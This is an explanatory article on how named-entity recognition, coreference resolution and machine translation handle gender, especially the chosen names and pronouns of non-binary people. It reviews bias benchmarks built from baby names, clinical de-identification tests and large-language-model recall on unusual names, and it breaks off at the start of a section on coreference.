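# Gender bias in named-entity recognition and coreference resolution, compared with machine translation

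## What do name recognition, coreference resolution and machine translation do with gender?

Named-entity recognition (NER), coreference resolution and machine translation are tasks in natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language. NER finds the names in a text and labels each with a type such as person, place or organisation. Coreference resolution groups the words and phrases in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. All three tasks deal with names, pronouns and words for people, so systems for any of them can make mistakes about gender.

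Research on the problem began with men and women. The best-known coreference tests, from 2018, check whether a system links "he" and "she" to occupations by stereotype. Research on non-binary people, whose gender is not simply male or female, followed a little later. The comparison between the three tasks goes back to *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021). The 19 non-binary respondents to its survey rated translation's harms as the most severe.

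### One short text, three tasks

This invented example is about a non-binary nurse who uses "they": "River Hale joined Northgate Hospital in May. The nurse likes the ward, and they often stay late."

An NER system adds labels to plain text: "River Hale" is a person, "Northgate Hospital" an organisation, "May" a date. It does not work out who did what, and its labels don't include gender. Gender comes in through the names, because a system does best on names like those in its training data. "River" is also an ordinary noun, so the system may label it as a place, label only "Hale", or miss the name entirely.

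A coreference system groups mentions, the words or phrases that refer to something, by what they refer to. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a passage in which "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he" all refer to the same man. In River's text, the correct group has three mentions: "River Hale", "the nurse" and "they". The baseline system in that competition examines every stretch of words up to a set length and predicts its antecedent, the earlier mention it refers back to. These links connect mentions into groups. A system can fail to recognise a word as a mention, which is a real risk with a pronoun it has rarely encountered, or it can recognise the mention but link it wrongly. Here the likely wrong link is from "they" to "Northgate Hospital", since English speakers often call an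 organisation "they". The system would then wrongly identify the hospital, rather than River, as the one who stayed late.

A translation system has to turn the English into, say, French, which has no everyday word for a nurse of unstated gender, only *infirmier* (masculine) and *infirmière* (feminine). The usual French equivalents of "they" are plural as well as gendered. The output "L'infirmière aime le service, et elles restent souvent tard" therefore refers to River as one woman in the first half and as several women in the second. French does have a newer non-binary pronoun, *iel*, which the dictionary *Le Robert* now lists, but a system must have learned it and must recognise that River's "they" calls for it.

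### Four kinds of gender

"Gender" means several things in these examples. Cao and Daumé (2021) draw on sociolinguistics to distinguish four of them in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*.

Social gender is the set of roles and traits that a society expects of men and women. Many people picture a woman when they hear "My cousin is a librarian" or "My cousin is a nurse", although no word in either sentence means "female".

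Words have referential gender only when they refer to a particular person and mark that person's gender. In English, mainly third-person pronouns do this, but nouns can too, as when "the policeman" refers to a certain man.

Lexical gender is a property of a word, whether or not the word refers to a particular person. "Mother", "uncle" and "Mrs." all have it. In "Every son loves his parents", "son" doesn't refer to a particular person, but "his" is still the natural pronoun because "son" is lexically male.

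Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that govern the form of other words, such as articles and adjectives. French and German have it. Cao and Daumé adopt the view that English does not, though some linguists dispute this.

These four kinds of gender often conflict. The German *Mädchen* ("girl") is grammatically neuter because of its diminutive ending, lexically female, and usually refers to someone female. But the idiom *Mädchen für alles*, a "girl for everything", can refer to a man. In River's text, "nurse" has only social gender, and "they" has indefinite referential gender. The French translation adds grammatical gender, so a system needs information that the English doesn't contain. Human translators face the same problem. Cao and Daumé give the example of the chef in Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, whose gender the book never mentions. Translators into languages with grammatical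 gender have chosen different genders for the chef.

The four kinds also help explain how a reader, or a system trained on readers' judgements, decides who a pronoun refers to. In "John and Mary visited her mother", most readers link "her" to Mary. Cao and Daumé describe a rough inference in which the reader guesses a person's gender from the name and checks whether it matches the gender of the pronoun. The check gives no answer for "Sue and Mary visited her mother", or for "Liang and Aditya visited her mother" if the reader does not know which genders those names usually suggest. Even when the check gives an answer, it can be wrong, because some people called John use "she".

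### Why pronouns and names do not reveal gender

No pronoun belongs to one gender. Dev and colleagues explain that not all non-binary people use "they", and that not everyone who uses it is non-binary. Some non-binary people use "he" or "she", as do many transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. A person may use one pronoun at work, where colleagues do not know their gender, and another among friends. Six of the 19 survey respondents used more than one set of pronouns. In *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022) write that a person can have any number of sets, including none. Someone with none may prefer that others repeat their name.

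"They" is the hardest English pronoun for a machine because it has so many uses. It can refer to several things or several people. Generic singular "they" refers to one unspecified person, as in "A student forgot their backpack", and English speakers have used it since the late 1300s. Personal singular "they" refers to one specific, known person, as in "Parker saw themself in the mirror", and its non-binary use goes back at least to the 1950s. Cao and Daumé cite the Merriam-Webster dictionary for both dates. The distinction matters for testing because a system can handle the backpack sentence and still fail on the Parker sentence, since older texts would have used "he" or "she" for a known, named person. Many English speakers still find the personal use less natural, though how much less depends on the context.

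Neopronouns are newer third-person pronouns that people use in place of "he", "she" or "they". The better-known ones date from at least the 1970s. Like the older pronouns, they have five forms: *xe* likes the ward, I met *xem*, *xyr* shift is over, the shift is *xyrs*, xe did it *xemself*. Other sets include *ze/zir* and *ey/em/eir*. Some people also build pronouns from nouns, such as *star/starself*, which seems to have begun around 2013. Linguists usually treat pronouns as a closed class, meaning that speakers hardly ever add new ones. Lauscher and colleagues argue that English pronouns are becoming an open class, in which case no fixed list in a program can be complete.

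Individual neopronouns are very rare in ordinary text. Lauscher and colleagues searched more than 127 million lines of Reddit posts from 2010 to 2021 for words ending in "-self". They found "themself" 24,697 times and "xemself" 24 times.

Names don't reliably indicate gender either. Lauscher and colleagues ask that software not assume someone named John uses "he", however often the two words occur together. Many trans and non-binary people also replace their deadname, the name they used before transition, with a chosen name. According to Dev and colleagues, non-binary people in Western countries often choose creative names, such as common nouns, words from nature, unusual spellings or single letters. Their source is an online list of names, which shows the range of these names better than their frequency. A system trained on ordinary name lists and news would probably miss such names.

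When a trans person changes their name, old articles, certificates and references may still carry their deadname and former pronouns. Software that fails to connect the two names loses part of the person's record, but connecting them may reveal to a stranger that the person is trans.

### Misgendering, erasure and two kinds of harm

Misgendering means referring to a person, intentionally or not, with a gendered word that does not match that person's gender. It also happens to cisgender people, whose gender corresponds to the sex assigned to them at birth. Cao and Daumé give the example of emails to women professors of computer science that open with "Dear Sir". Erasure is a broader term, which Dev and colleagues use for anything that invalidates or obscures non-binary identities, intentionally or not. Their example is Genderify, a service that classified people as male or female by name,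 email address or username and had no category for anyone else. They also hypothesize that erasure reinforces itself because systems trained on text without non-binary people produce more such text, which then influences authors and later systems, but they did not measure this.

Researchers commonly divide the harms of such systems into representational and allocational harm, following 2017 work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays, demeans or leaves out a group. It includes under-representation and failures to recognise members of the group, as *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes, so an NER system causes it by failing to recognise "River" as a name. Allocational harm occurs when a system withholds a good such as a job, loan or service. Representational harm can lead to allocational harm, though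 *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds that it can also be damaging in its own right.

How much allocational harm language software does is debatable. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) holds that language systems are less prone to it because institutions do not typically use them to hand out opportunities. CV screening is an obvious exception. Cao and Daumé (2020), in the first version of *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, describe a job candidate who has transitioned and changed his pronouns. A program that extracts work experience from his documents may miss some of his jobs. The example is hypothetical, like most in this literature. Researchers usually measure whether a system works less well for some people than for others, rather than harm itself. A gap in accuracy makes harm more likely, but how much harm follows depends on where the system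 is used.

### Where the tasks run

Hospitals, courts and companies use NER to black out names before they share a document, so any name it misses stays readable. CV parsers use it to pick out the applicant, employers and places of study. Search engines and question-answering systems also use it, as do tools that build knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Coreference resolution helps software summarise a document or gather everything it contains about one person. Cao and Daumé describe a search engine that ranks pages partly by how often they refer to the person in the query. If the coreference component cannot link the pronoun "xyr" to the name of the person it refers to, pages about that person rank lower.

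In all these uses, the person affected never sees the faulty step. Cao and Daumé concede that this makes it harder to trace a harm to coreference than to software that people use directly. Translation is different because people read its output, so a wrong pronoun is visible.

A single language model can now summarise, answer questions or translate without a separate component for names or pronouns. There is then often no list of labels or groups to inspect, and a wrong pronoun in the finished summary may be the only sign of the error. Language models can still write out the labels when people want them. Older NER systems assign a label to each word, while the language models tested in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) reproduce the sentence with the labels inserted in brackets. After further training on labelled examples, the best of these models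 had an F1 score of 93.9 on a standard news benchmark, against 93.6 for the best older system in the comparison. F1 has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds.

Without that further training, results are much weaker. On German texts, *NER-D* (2026) reports average scores of only 43 to 51 for models given instructions but no examples. Coreference shows a similar pattern. In the 19-language 2026 competition that Novák and colleagues describe, the best specialised system scored 77.1 and the best further-trained language model 74.3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, given instructions and a few examples, scored 46.2, below the organisers' baseline of 54.5. Haiku is a small model, and this entry did especially badly on pronouns that languages such as Spanish leave out, so the result is a poor guide to what the strongest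 models can do in English. The competition scores are also averages over all kinds of mention, so a pronoun as rare as "xe" barely affects them.

Language models already lead in translation. Most of the 36 entries in the main 2025 competition used them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out best overall (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In specialised tests in the same competition, the leading systems still had trouble with gender choice and agreement in particular language pairs.

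## How is gender bias in name recognition measured?

Researchers measure gender bias in NER by putting many names into the same sentences, running a system on them and comparing how often it recognises women's and men's names. The results depend partly on how the system, often called a tagger, assigns labels.

### How a tagger labels a name

A tagger gives every word one label. In the usual scheme, B marks a word that begins an entity, I a word that continues it (is "inside" it) and O a word outside any entity. B and I also carry a type, such as PER for a person or ORG for an organisation:

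| River | Hale | joined | Northgate | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | I-ORG |

The difference between B and I matters when two names are next to each other. In "They gave Dana River's keys", tagging both "Dana" and "River" as B marks two people, while tagging "Dana" as B and "River" as I marks one person called Dana River.

A tagger that misses "River" labels it O, and one that mistakes it for a place labels it B-LOC. A tagger's label depends on both the word itself and its context. The context is enough in "My name is X", because X has to be a person, but not in "I love X", where X could be something else.

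Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, separated the evidence from a word itself from the evidence in its context. On a standard news test, a full tagger had an F1 score of 91.0, a classifier that saw only the word scored 77.2, and a tagger that saw only the context scored 59.8. A look-up table of words from the training data also did better than context alone, at 67.7. Context is often a weak clue for people too. When annotators saw only the context of 200 words that the context-only tagger had got wrong, they chose the right label for 23.5% of them. So if a name is rare in the training data, the rest of the sentence often can't make up for it.

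### The first benchmark

Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues built the first benchmark for gender bias in NER in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (2019). They took American baby names from official records for 1880 to 2018 and put each name into nine templates. One was the name alone, and the others were short sentences such as "Charlotte is a person", "Charlotte is eating food" and "Charlotte is a doctor". They then tested five widely used models: Flair, CoreNLP, and the small, medium and large versions of spaCy.

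They counted three types of error. A Type 1 error is any failure to label the name as a person. In a Type 2 error, the tagger gives the name some other label, such as location, and in a Type 3 error, it gives the name no label. The Type 2 and Type 3 rates therefore add up to the Type 1 rate.

Each rate has an unweighted and a weighted version:

unweighted error = Σ wrong(n) ÷ number of names

weighted error = Σ [wrong(n) × freq(n)] ÷ Σ freq(n)

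Each sum covers all the girls' names or all the boys' names from one year. For each name n, wrong(n) is 1 if the tagger made the error and 0 otherwise, and freq(n) is the number of babies given that name. The unweighted rate is therefore the share of names on which the tagger made the error, and the weighted rate is the share of babies given those names.

The two can give very different pictures. Take an invented year with 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys, who have four names each:

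| | Names the tagger gets right | Names it gets wrong | Unweighted Type 1 error | Weighted Type 1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | Emily (500), Ruth (80) | Charlotte (400), Wren (20) | 2 of 4 = 50% | 420 of 1,000 = 42% |
| Boys | Jacob (500), Ethan (470) | Roman (20), King (10) | 2 of 4 = 50% | 30 of 1,000 = 3% |

The unweighted error rates show no gender gap. By the weighted rates, a girl is 14 times as likely as a boy to have a name the tagger gets wrong. If the tagger labels Charlotte as a place and leaves Wren unlabelled, the girls' weighted error rate of 42% splits into a Type 2 rate of 40% (Charlotte) and a Type 3 rate of 2% (Wren).

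In real populations, a small share of names also covers most people. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of a century of Israeli first names, in which names with more than 100 bearers made up under 3% of the names but covered 91% of the people. Rare names therefore hardly affect a weighted rate but dominate an unweighted one, which makes the unweighted rate more informative for people with unusual names.

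In the template "X is a person", all five models had higher weighted error rates for girls' names than for boys' on all three types of error. The unweighted rates showed the same pattern, with four marginal exceptions. Charlotte was one of the ten most popular American girls' names in 2018, yet the models almost always labelled it a location. Of the girls' names that Flair got wrong, the five most common in 2018 were Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora, and it labelled them all as locations. About 39,500 babies had these five names, compared with about 20,900 for the five most common boys' names that Flair got wrong, led by Christian and Jordan.

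Newer versions were not reliably better, and some were worse. When spaCy's medium model went from version 2.0 to 2.1, its weighted Type 1 error rose, on average about twice as much for female names as for male ones. CoreNLP 3.9 labelled more words than version 3.8, so it skipped fewer names but mislabelled more of them. For example, version 3.8 gave "June" no label, while 3.9 labelled it as a date. The overall error rate stayed the same, but the increase in wrong labels was larger for female names.

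Mehrabi and colleagues also examined CoNLL 2003 and OntoNotes 5, two datasets commonly used to train taggers. In the training portion of each, 42% of the distinct names were female and 58% were male. In the baby-name records, 62% of the distinct names were female, because American parents choose from a wider range of names for girls. Since taggers rely heavily on the name itself, the smaller share of female names in the training data is a plausible cause of the gap, but the researchers did not test this by retraining a model on balanced data.

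### Gender crossed with race

In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020), Mishra, He and Belli chose 123 first names typical of eight groups: Black, White, Hispanic and Muslim women and men. They put every combination of three names into templates to generate 217 million sentences, such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash". They measured accuracy as the share of cases in which a tagger labelled the name as a person.

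| Tagger | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural tagger with ConceptNet vectors | 70% (Black women) | 96% (White men) |
| Neural tagger with GloVe vectors | 79% (Hispanic men) | 97% (White men) |
| Neural tagger with ELMo vectors | 81% (Muslim women) | 93% (Muslim men) |
| CoreNLP | 79% (Black women) | 97% (White women) |
| spaCy, large | 78% (Black men) | 96% (White women) |
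| spaCy, small | 30% (Black women) | 77% (White men) |

The first three taggers have the same design and differ in their word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. The developers of the ConceptNet vectors had already tried to remove gender and ethnic bias from them, yet the tagger that used them had the widest range of the three. The tagger that used ELMo, which builds its vectors from the letters of a word, had the narrowest.

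Race mattered more than gender, and the gender gap did not always favour the same gender. CoreNLP recognised 79% of Black women's names and 89% of Black men's, while the large spaCy model recognised 89% of Black women's names and 78% of Black men's. An average over all women and all men would obscure both gaps. The CoNLL training data again seems to be part of the explanation. The men's names on the list appear 323 times in that data and the women's 47 times, and the Black women's names do not appear at all.

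Each group has only 15 or 16 names, so a single name that a tagger always misses lowers the group's accuracy by more than six points. The exact ranking of the groups is therefore less reliable than the general advantage of White names, which ranked first in five of the six taggers.

### Do taggers still do worse on women's names?

Later tests do not show a consistent disadvantage for women's names. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine systems that remove names from hospital records, using full names in long clinical notes. All nine recognised female names at least as well as male names, and the gaps were small. The study measured recall, the share of real names that a system finds. The average difference between a group's recall and overall recall was at most 1.3 percentage points for gender, compared with up to 4.5 for race. Further training on diverse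 names narrowed the racial gaps.

In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested name recognition by putting New York baby names into customer-service messages. Amazon's tool missed more of the boys' names (25.6%) than the girls' (23.7%), while Google's missed more of the girls' (39.8%) than the boys' (33.1%). The direction of the gap evidently depends on the system, the names and the text, so the 2019 result doesn't hold for taggers in general.

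Large language models make few mistakes on common names of either gender. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on the 100 most popular American names for boys and the 100 most popular for girls over the past century. Eleven models found at least 96% of the names. GPT-5-mini found 99.6%, so even if all its misses were girls' names, the gap would be under one percentage point. The 12 models found only 59% to 87% of real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or mineral. Popular names have become too easy a test, so benchmarks need rare names to expose the remaining errors.

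### Can a name stand in for a gender?

All these comparisons sort names by gender, and Gautam and colleagues argue that names are a poor proxy for it. The associations vary from place to place. Andrea, for example, is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. Some names, such as Alex in the United States, suggest no particular gender, and many Chinese names lose their gender association when written in Latin letters. Researchers also can't know how often a guess is wrong without asking the people concerned. In a 2023 study that did ask, tools that guess gender or race from names had overall error rates between 4.6% and 86%. For non-binary people the error rate is almost always 100%, because the tools have no category for them.

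Language models have not removed the problem. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) tested Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku on first names from French records, and they correctly identified only 7% to 14% of the gender-neutral ones. A model can also seem more accurate than it is by skipping hard cases. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) found that Claude Haiku labelled the race of only half the voters in their sample. When they limited a traditional tool to the half it was most confident about, it was more accurate than Claude Haiku.

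Gautam and colleagues accept studies of what a model associates with a name. They find it "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about bias from imaginary people with gendered names, but they reject conclusions about real people that rest only on the assumption that names reveal identity.

Mansfield and colleagues, who agree that names are not a proxy for gender, give the best reply. If most people with a certain name have said that they belong to group A, and a system misses that name more often than names common in group B, then members of group A run a higher risk that the system will expose their names. This argument requires statistics about who has the name, but no guess about any individual, because a man called Charlotte runs the same risk as a woman called Charlotte.

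This reply works for NER because the tagger gets the name itself right or wrong. It would not work where a name is used only to signal a person's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 14.8 million requests for advice and signalled the user's race or gender in several ways, including a first name and an outright statement. The size and even the direction of the difference between groups changed with the signal.

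Even in NER, the reply supports only a limited claim. Baby-name records list the sex officials registered at birth and the name the parents chose. A weighted error rate therefore describes babies on the girls' or boys' list, not adult women and men, some of whom have changed their name or live as another gender. The data do not fully support Mehrabi and colleagues' conclusion that the errors affect more women than men.

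Another approach is to use text by people who state their own gender. Zhao, Niazi and Rios (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Gender Bias in Chemical Named Entity Recognition Models*, collected posts from a medical forum where users introduce themselves with tags such as "I [F34]". They tested taggers that look for drugs and other chemicals, and found that many of the taggers missed contraceptives, a problem that a test using lists of names could not have revealed. But the method measures differences in what people write about, so it cannot replace a test of names. The dataset also includes only male and female authors.

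### What two lists of names hide

Mehrabi and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues both sort names into female and male, which can hide serious errors on names that fit neither group. Suppose a tagger misses 5% of clearly female names, 5% of clearly male names and 40% of the names that girls and boys share. In the baby-name benchmark, a shared name such as Jordan is on both lists, so its errors raise both rates and the gap between them can stay at zero. The list of 123 names instead leaves out most shared names, because it consists of names that are each typical of one group.

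Many names that non-binary people choose for themselves are missing, because parents rarely give them to babies. The American records also omit any name given to fewer than five babies of one sex in a year.

Xiao and colleagues found that most of their systems recognised a name more often when its usual gender matched nearby words such as "Mr" or "daughter", although the estimates were imprecise. Comparing average scores for female and male names does not show this effect. A trans or non-binary patient's records may well lack that match.

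Mansfield and colleagues reported results for a third group of 13 New York names, for which neither sex made up at least 90% of the babies. All three systems they tested missed these names most often. Amazon's tool missed 32% of them, compared with 24% of the girls' names. Google's missed 43%, compared with 40%, and Microsoft's missed 27%, compared with 25%. Thirteen names were too few for a significance test.

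## Are names that non-binary people choose recognised as names?

Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people familiar with AI, who expected NER systems not to recognise many of the names that non-binary people choose. The respondents tried an NER system in an online demonstration of the AllenNLP software, and 16 of them could see or imagine bad outcomes for non-binary people.

They worried most that taggers would miss chosen names that are common nouns, unusual spellings or single letters. The demonstration gave some evidence of this for single letters, since it did not tag "A Boyd" as a person. They imagined that, as a result, a CV scanner might reject an applicant for "not having a name", or an identity check might classify an account as not belonging to a human.

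Respondents also complained that taggers label neopronouns and singular "they" as something other than a person. This is only partly an NER problem. A standard tagger labels names, so it should give "xe" no label, just as it gives "she" none. A tagger could plausibly mislabel "Xe" as an organisation, since Dev and colleagues found that "Xe" in English Wikipedia is mostly the name of an organisation. Whether "they" means one person or several is a question for coreference resolution.

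Another complaint was about taggers that label people as either "Person-male" or "Person-female". These taggers have no correct label for someone who is neither, so they mislabel every such person, even when they find the name. Developers can avoid this by using a single label for people, since finding a name doesn't require knowing the person's gender.

### The missing benchmark

No published benchmark appears to measure how well NER systems recognise the names that non-binary people choose for themselves. *Queer NLP* (2026), by Weber, Wang and colleagues, reviews 86 papers on language technology and LGBTQIA+ people. It lists NER among the relevant tasks, but the studies of faulty systems it describes alongside NER are about coreference.

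Suitable names are easy to find. *I'm fully who I am* (2023) takes Avery, Pat, Kerry, Jaime and Peyton from a list on the Nonbinary Wiki, but uses them to check coreference tools. *ProText* (2026) includes texts about people called Parker and Kai, and measures whether language models misgender people when rewriting such texts. These names are also easy to recognise because many parents give them to babies, so a tagger could recognise them all and still miss "A Boyd".

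A list of names also doesn't show how many people use each name, or how those people identify. Mansfield and colleagues suggested a database where people would contribute their own name and identity. Without one, the evidence is indirect and comes from names that resemble chosen names because they have no clear gender, are also ordinary words, or have an unusual length or spelling.

### Names with no clear gender, or an unexpected one

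The three data-masking systems that Mansfield and colleagues tested did worst on the 13 New York baby names without a strong link to one gender. On these names, Amazon's false negative rate, the share of real names it failed to find, was 7.7 percentage points above its average for all the names. Google's was 6.5 points above and Microsoft's 2.2. With only 13 names in the group, a system's rate rises by 7.7 points if it always misses one name instead of always finding it.

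Race explains only a small part of Google's gap. Google's system missed 63% of Black girls' names and only 25% of White boys' names, and the published counts imply that 3 of the 13 names are typical of Black babies, a slightly larger share than in the full list. But if the system had missed the 13 names at its average rate for each racial group, it would have missed about 38% of them, not 43%.

The agreement between three separate systems is still some evidence that such names are harder to recognise. It is weaker evidence about the names non-binary adults choose, because these names belong to children born between 2011 and 2018, whose parents chose them, and because a name that is 88% male falls into the same group as one that is split evenly.

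Xiao and colleagues tested nine name-removal systems on 16 sets of names, each with 20 first names and 20 last names, that varied by gender, race, popularity and decade. They put random pairings into 100 templates made from real hospital discharge records, producing 16,000 notes with 116,160 name mentions. They left the study of non-binary people to future work.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless came close to testing this question, because they counted popularity separately for each sex, so some of their "rare" names are not rare overall. The rare girls' names include Glenn, Lyle and Heath, and the rare boys' names include Nicki, Leslee and Marti. Most of the systems recognised fewer of the rare names than of the popular ones. But on average they did better on the rare names than on more popular Asian names, so an unexpected gender was not the biggest obstacle.

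Every system except spaCy also did better when nearby words matched the name's usual gender. Changing the pronouns in each note to match the name would have made the test easier, but Xiao and colleagues argue that a system should still find the name when a patient's records contain the wrong pronouns. They compared only names and contexts that suggest a man or a woman, so the comparison doesn't show how the systems handle the gender-neutral title "Mx" or names with no usual gender.

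### Names that are also ordinary words

There is stronger evidence that a second meaning makes a name harder to recognise. Mansfield and colleagues used WordNet, a database of English word meanings, to pick out first names that also mean something else. On average, the three systems missed 42% of these names and 24% of the others. The hardest names included Major, Royal, Young and Said.

The systems recognise some names that are also ordinary nouns better than others. Their average false negative rate was 60% lower for Joy than for Blessing. Mansfield and colleagues present this as an example of a wider racial gap, since Joy is mainly an Asian name in their data and Blessing mainly a Black one.

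In the hospital notes, too, the names that systems missed most often usually had another English meaning. The two full names with the lowest recall were An Dizon and An Son, and Cleveland Spikes was the fifth lowest. Xiao and colleagues ran a separate test on first names that all have a second meaning. Several of them, such as Forest, June and Ivory, would fit the respondents' description of chosen names. Most of the systems scored much higher when finding only the last name counted as correct. So a system may black out "Hale" in "River Hale" but leave "River", the more distinctive part of the name, readable.

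When a name could also be a word, a system has to use the rest of the sentence to recognise it as a name, and some sentences help much more than others. Mansfield and colleagues used 32 templates from real customer-service chats, and the average false negative rate ranged from 6% to 100% depending on the template. Two of the hardest hospital templates contained long medication histories in which names were scattered with few clues that they were names.

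Large language models are good at recognising common names that have a second meaning. The test by Pham and colleagues uses 200 popular American names, including Amber, Grace, Virginia, Austin and Jordan, and GPT-5-mini made so few errors that it must have recognised each of these five at least once. A chosen name such as "Moss" is harder to recognise because it is a common word but a rare name, and no published test of language models seems to cover such names.

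Pham and colleagues came closest to testing this, using more than 4,000 Reddit usernames that look like hyphenated phrases, such as "day-of-the-dog". GPT-5-mini found 37% of them, compared with 87% of the usernames of 200 very active accounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% and 82%, respectively. People made up the hyphenated usernames for themselves from ordinary words, as some non-binary people do with their names. But few people introduce themselves with a hyphenated phrase, and a username has no last name next to it to help a model recognise it, so the figures probably exaggerate the problem for personal names.

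### Short names and unusual spellings

Mansfield and colleagues found failures similar to "A Boyd" when they tested the names of members of the US Congress. The five names that the systems missed most often included "A. Ferguson" and "A. McEachin". The systems missed only 7% to 13% of the Congress names, because a full name gives a system more information than a first name alone. In their other data, the systems did best on first names of six or seven letters and worse as names got shorter. Among the hardest were Man, My, In, Do and So, which are also English words. "A" is an extreme case of the same problem, because it is a single letter and one of the most common words in English.

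Tests of NER often leave out unusual spellings. Mishra and colleagues, for example, removed the accents from Hispanic names because the accented forms were more often missing from the taggers' vocabularies. This made the comparison between groups fairer, but it also removed a difficulty that people with accented names face.

Pham and colleagues built AmBench, a benchmark that tests unusual spellings. They collected real names from genealogy websites and other public sources, and kept those exactly one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, bacterium or mineral. Examples are Canad, Versache and Adomite (from the mineral adamite). They removed any name that exactly matched something other than a person in the Wikidata database, which left about 12,000 names.

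The researchers then had GPT-4o write pairs of short sentences with a blank that could hold either a person's name or the name of the other thing and still make sense. One mineral template begins "I eagerly learned about", followed by the name. Two people checked the templates, and the researchers chose 25, five for each type of name. Each name went into five templates, which produced roughly 60,000 test cases.

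The table gives recall for some of the 12 language models. The look-alike column is an average over all five types, weighted by the number of names in each.

| Model | Popular names | All look-alike names | Like a place | Like an organisation | Like a mineral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 98% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 97% | 68% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 80% | 98% | 46% | 61% |
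| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 87% | 59% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 69% | 85% | 67% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.2% | 59% | 86% | 47% | 3% |

Recall fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 25 for GPT-5 and 37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only the small Llama 3.1 8B showed no drop. It found 87% of both kinds of name, but it also often listed names that were not in the text.

The type of error matters when a tool masks names for privacy. The models tended to label organisation-like names as organisations, so a tool that also masks organisations would still hide them. They often left mineral-like names out of their answers, so those names would stay readable. Most models also found at least 10% of the names in some sentences but missed them in others.

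AmBench's sentences deliberately give little evidence that the name belongs to a person, which makes the test hard. Pham and colleagues also gave a sample of the sentences to 204 people, using names that models often got wrong. On average, participants classified 66% of the look-alike names as human, but only 33% of the mineral-like ones.

The wording of the templates may explain some of the differences between types. Every place template refers to the named person as "she" or "her", and all 12 models found at least 80% of the place-like names. The other templates use "the manager" or "the subject". A familiar pronoun probably helps models recognise a name, although the names also differ between types. Replacing "she" with "they" or "xe" would show whether models miss more names when a non-binary person uses those pronouns, but AmBench has no such version.

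Much of the problem looks fixable. When Pham and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to watch for unusual names and gave it one example, its recall rose from 78% to 95%. This is an optimistic estimate, because the example closely resembled the test sentences. The June 2026 version of the paper adds results for two newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which found 92% to 93% of the look-alike names and almost all the popular ones without such help. The researchers conclude that the benchmark needs to be harder. The paper predates the current leading models, which may do better still.

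These results apply to the respondents' complaint about unusual spellings, but not to the one about common nouns. The Wikidata check was meant to remove names that also name other things, so a high score on AmBench does not show that a model would recognise "River" as a name.

A model can also handle two names differently even when the people who have them are socially similar. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compares first names with matching links to race and gender. One name may still be better supported in the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of words and word fragments into which it splits text. This difference remains detectable inside the model and can affect its results. If a test balances names only by gender, an effect of spelling can therefore look like an effect of gender.

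### Guessing a gender is a different task

Some research on gender-neutral names tests how language models guess gender from a name. Because the model is given the name, the results don't show whether it would find that name in a text. A tagger, by contrast, must recognise "River Hale" as a person, which it can do without determining River's gender. The text usually makes clear whether "River" is a name, even though a name alone isn't enough to determine someone's gender.

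*Beyond Binary Gender Labels* tested how well five language models label first names as male, female or neutral, and concluded that most got under 40% of the neutral names right. On American names, Llama 3 identified 13% of the neutral ones, GPT-3.5 16%, Claude 3 Haiku 30% and Mixtral 53%. Llama 2 identified nearly 100%, but it labelled almost every name neutral and got only 2% of the male names and 6% of the female names right.

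The low scores depend partly on the definition of a neutral name. A name counted as neutral if at least 10% of the babies who received it in a given year were girls and at least 10% were boys. "Male" is therefore a wrong answer for a name given to 88 boys and 12 girls, although it is right for most of those children. A name's classification can also change over time. Victory was a male name in 1933, a female one in 2000 and a neutral one in 2016. Yet telling Claude 3 Haiku the year of birth lowered its score on neutral American names from 30% to 7%.

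This failure is avoidable. BERT, an older and much smaller model, identified 91% of the neutral American names after training on labelled examples. But even a perfect score would show only that a model has learned how parents use a name. Some newer models often decline to guess personal characteristics, as Claude Haiku did when Pipal and colleagues asked it for voters' race. A model can reasonably decline to guess someone's gender, but a tagger that leaves a real name unlabelled has made a mistake.

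## How does a coreference system lose track of a non-binary person?

After software recognises "River Hale" as a name, it still has to link that name to later mentions of River, such as "the nurse" and "they". A coreference system does this by scoring possible links, and the scores show why it misses some pronouns and links others wrongly.

### How the system chooses an antecedent

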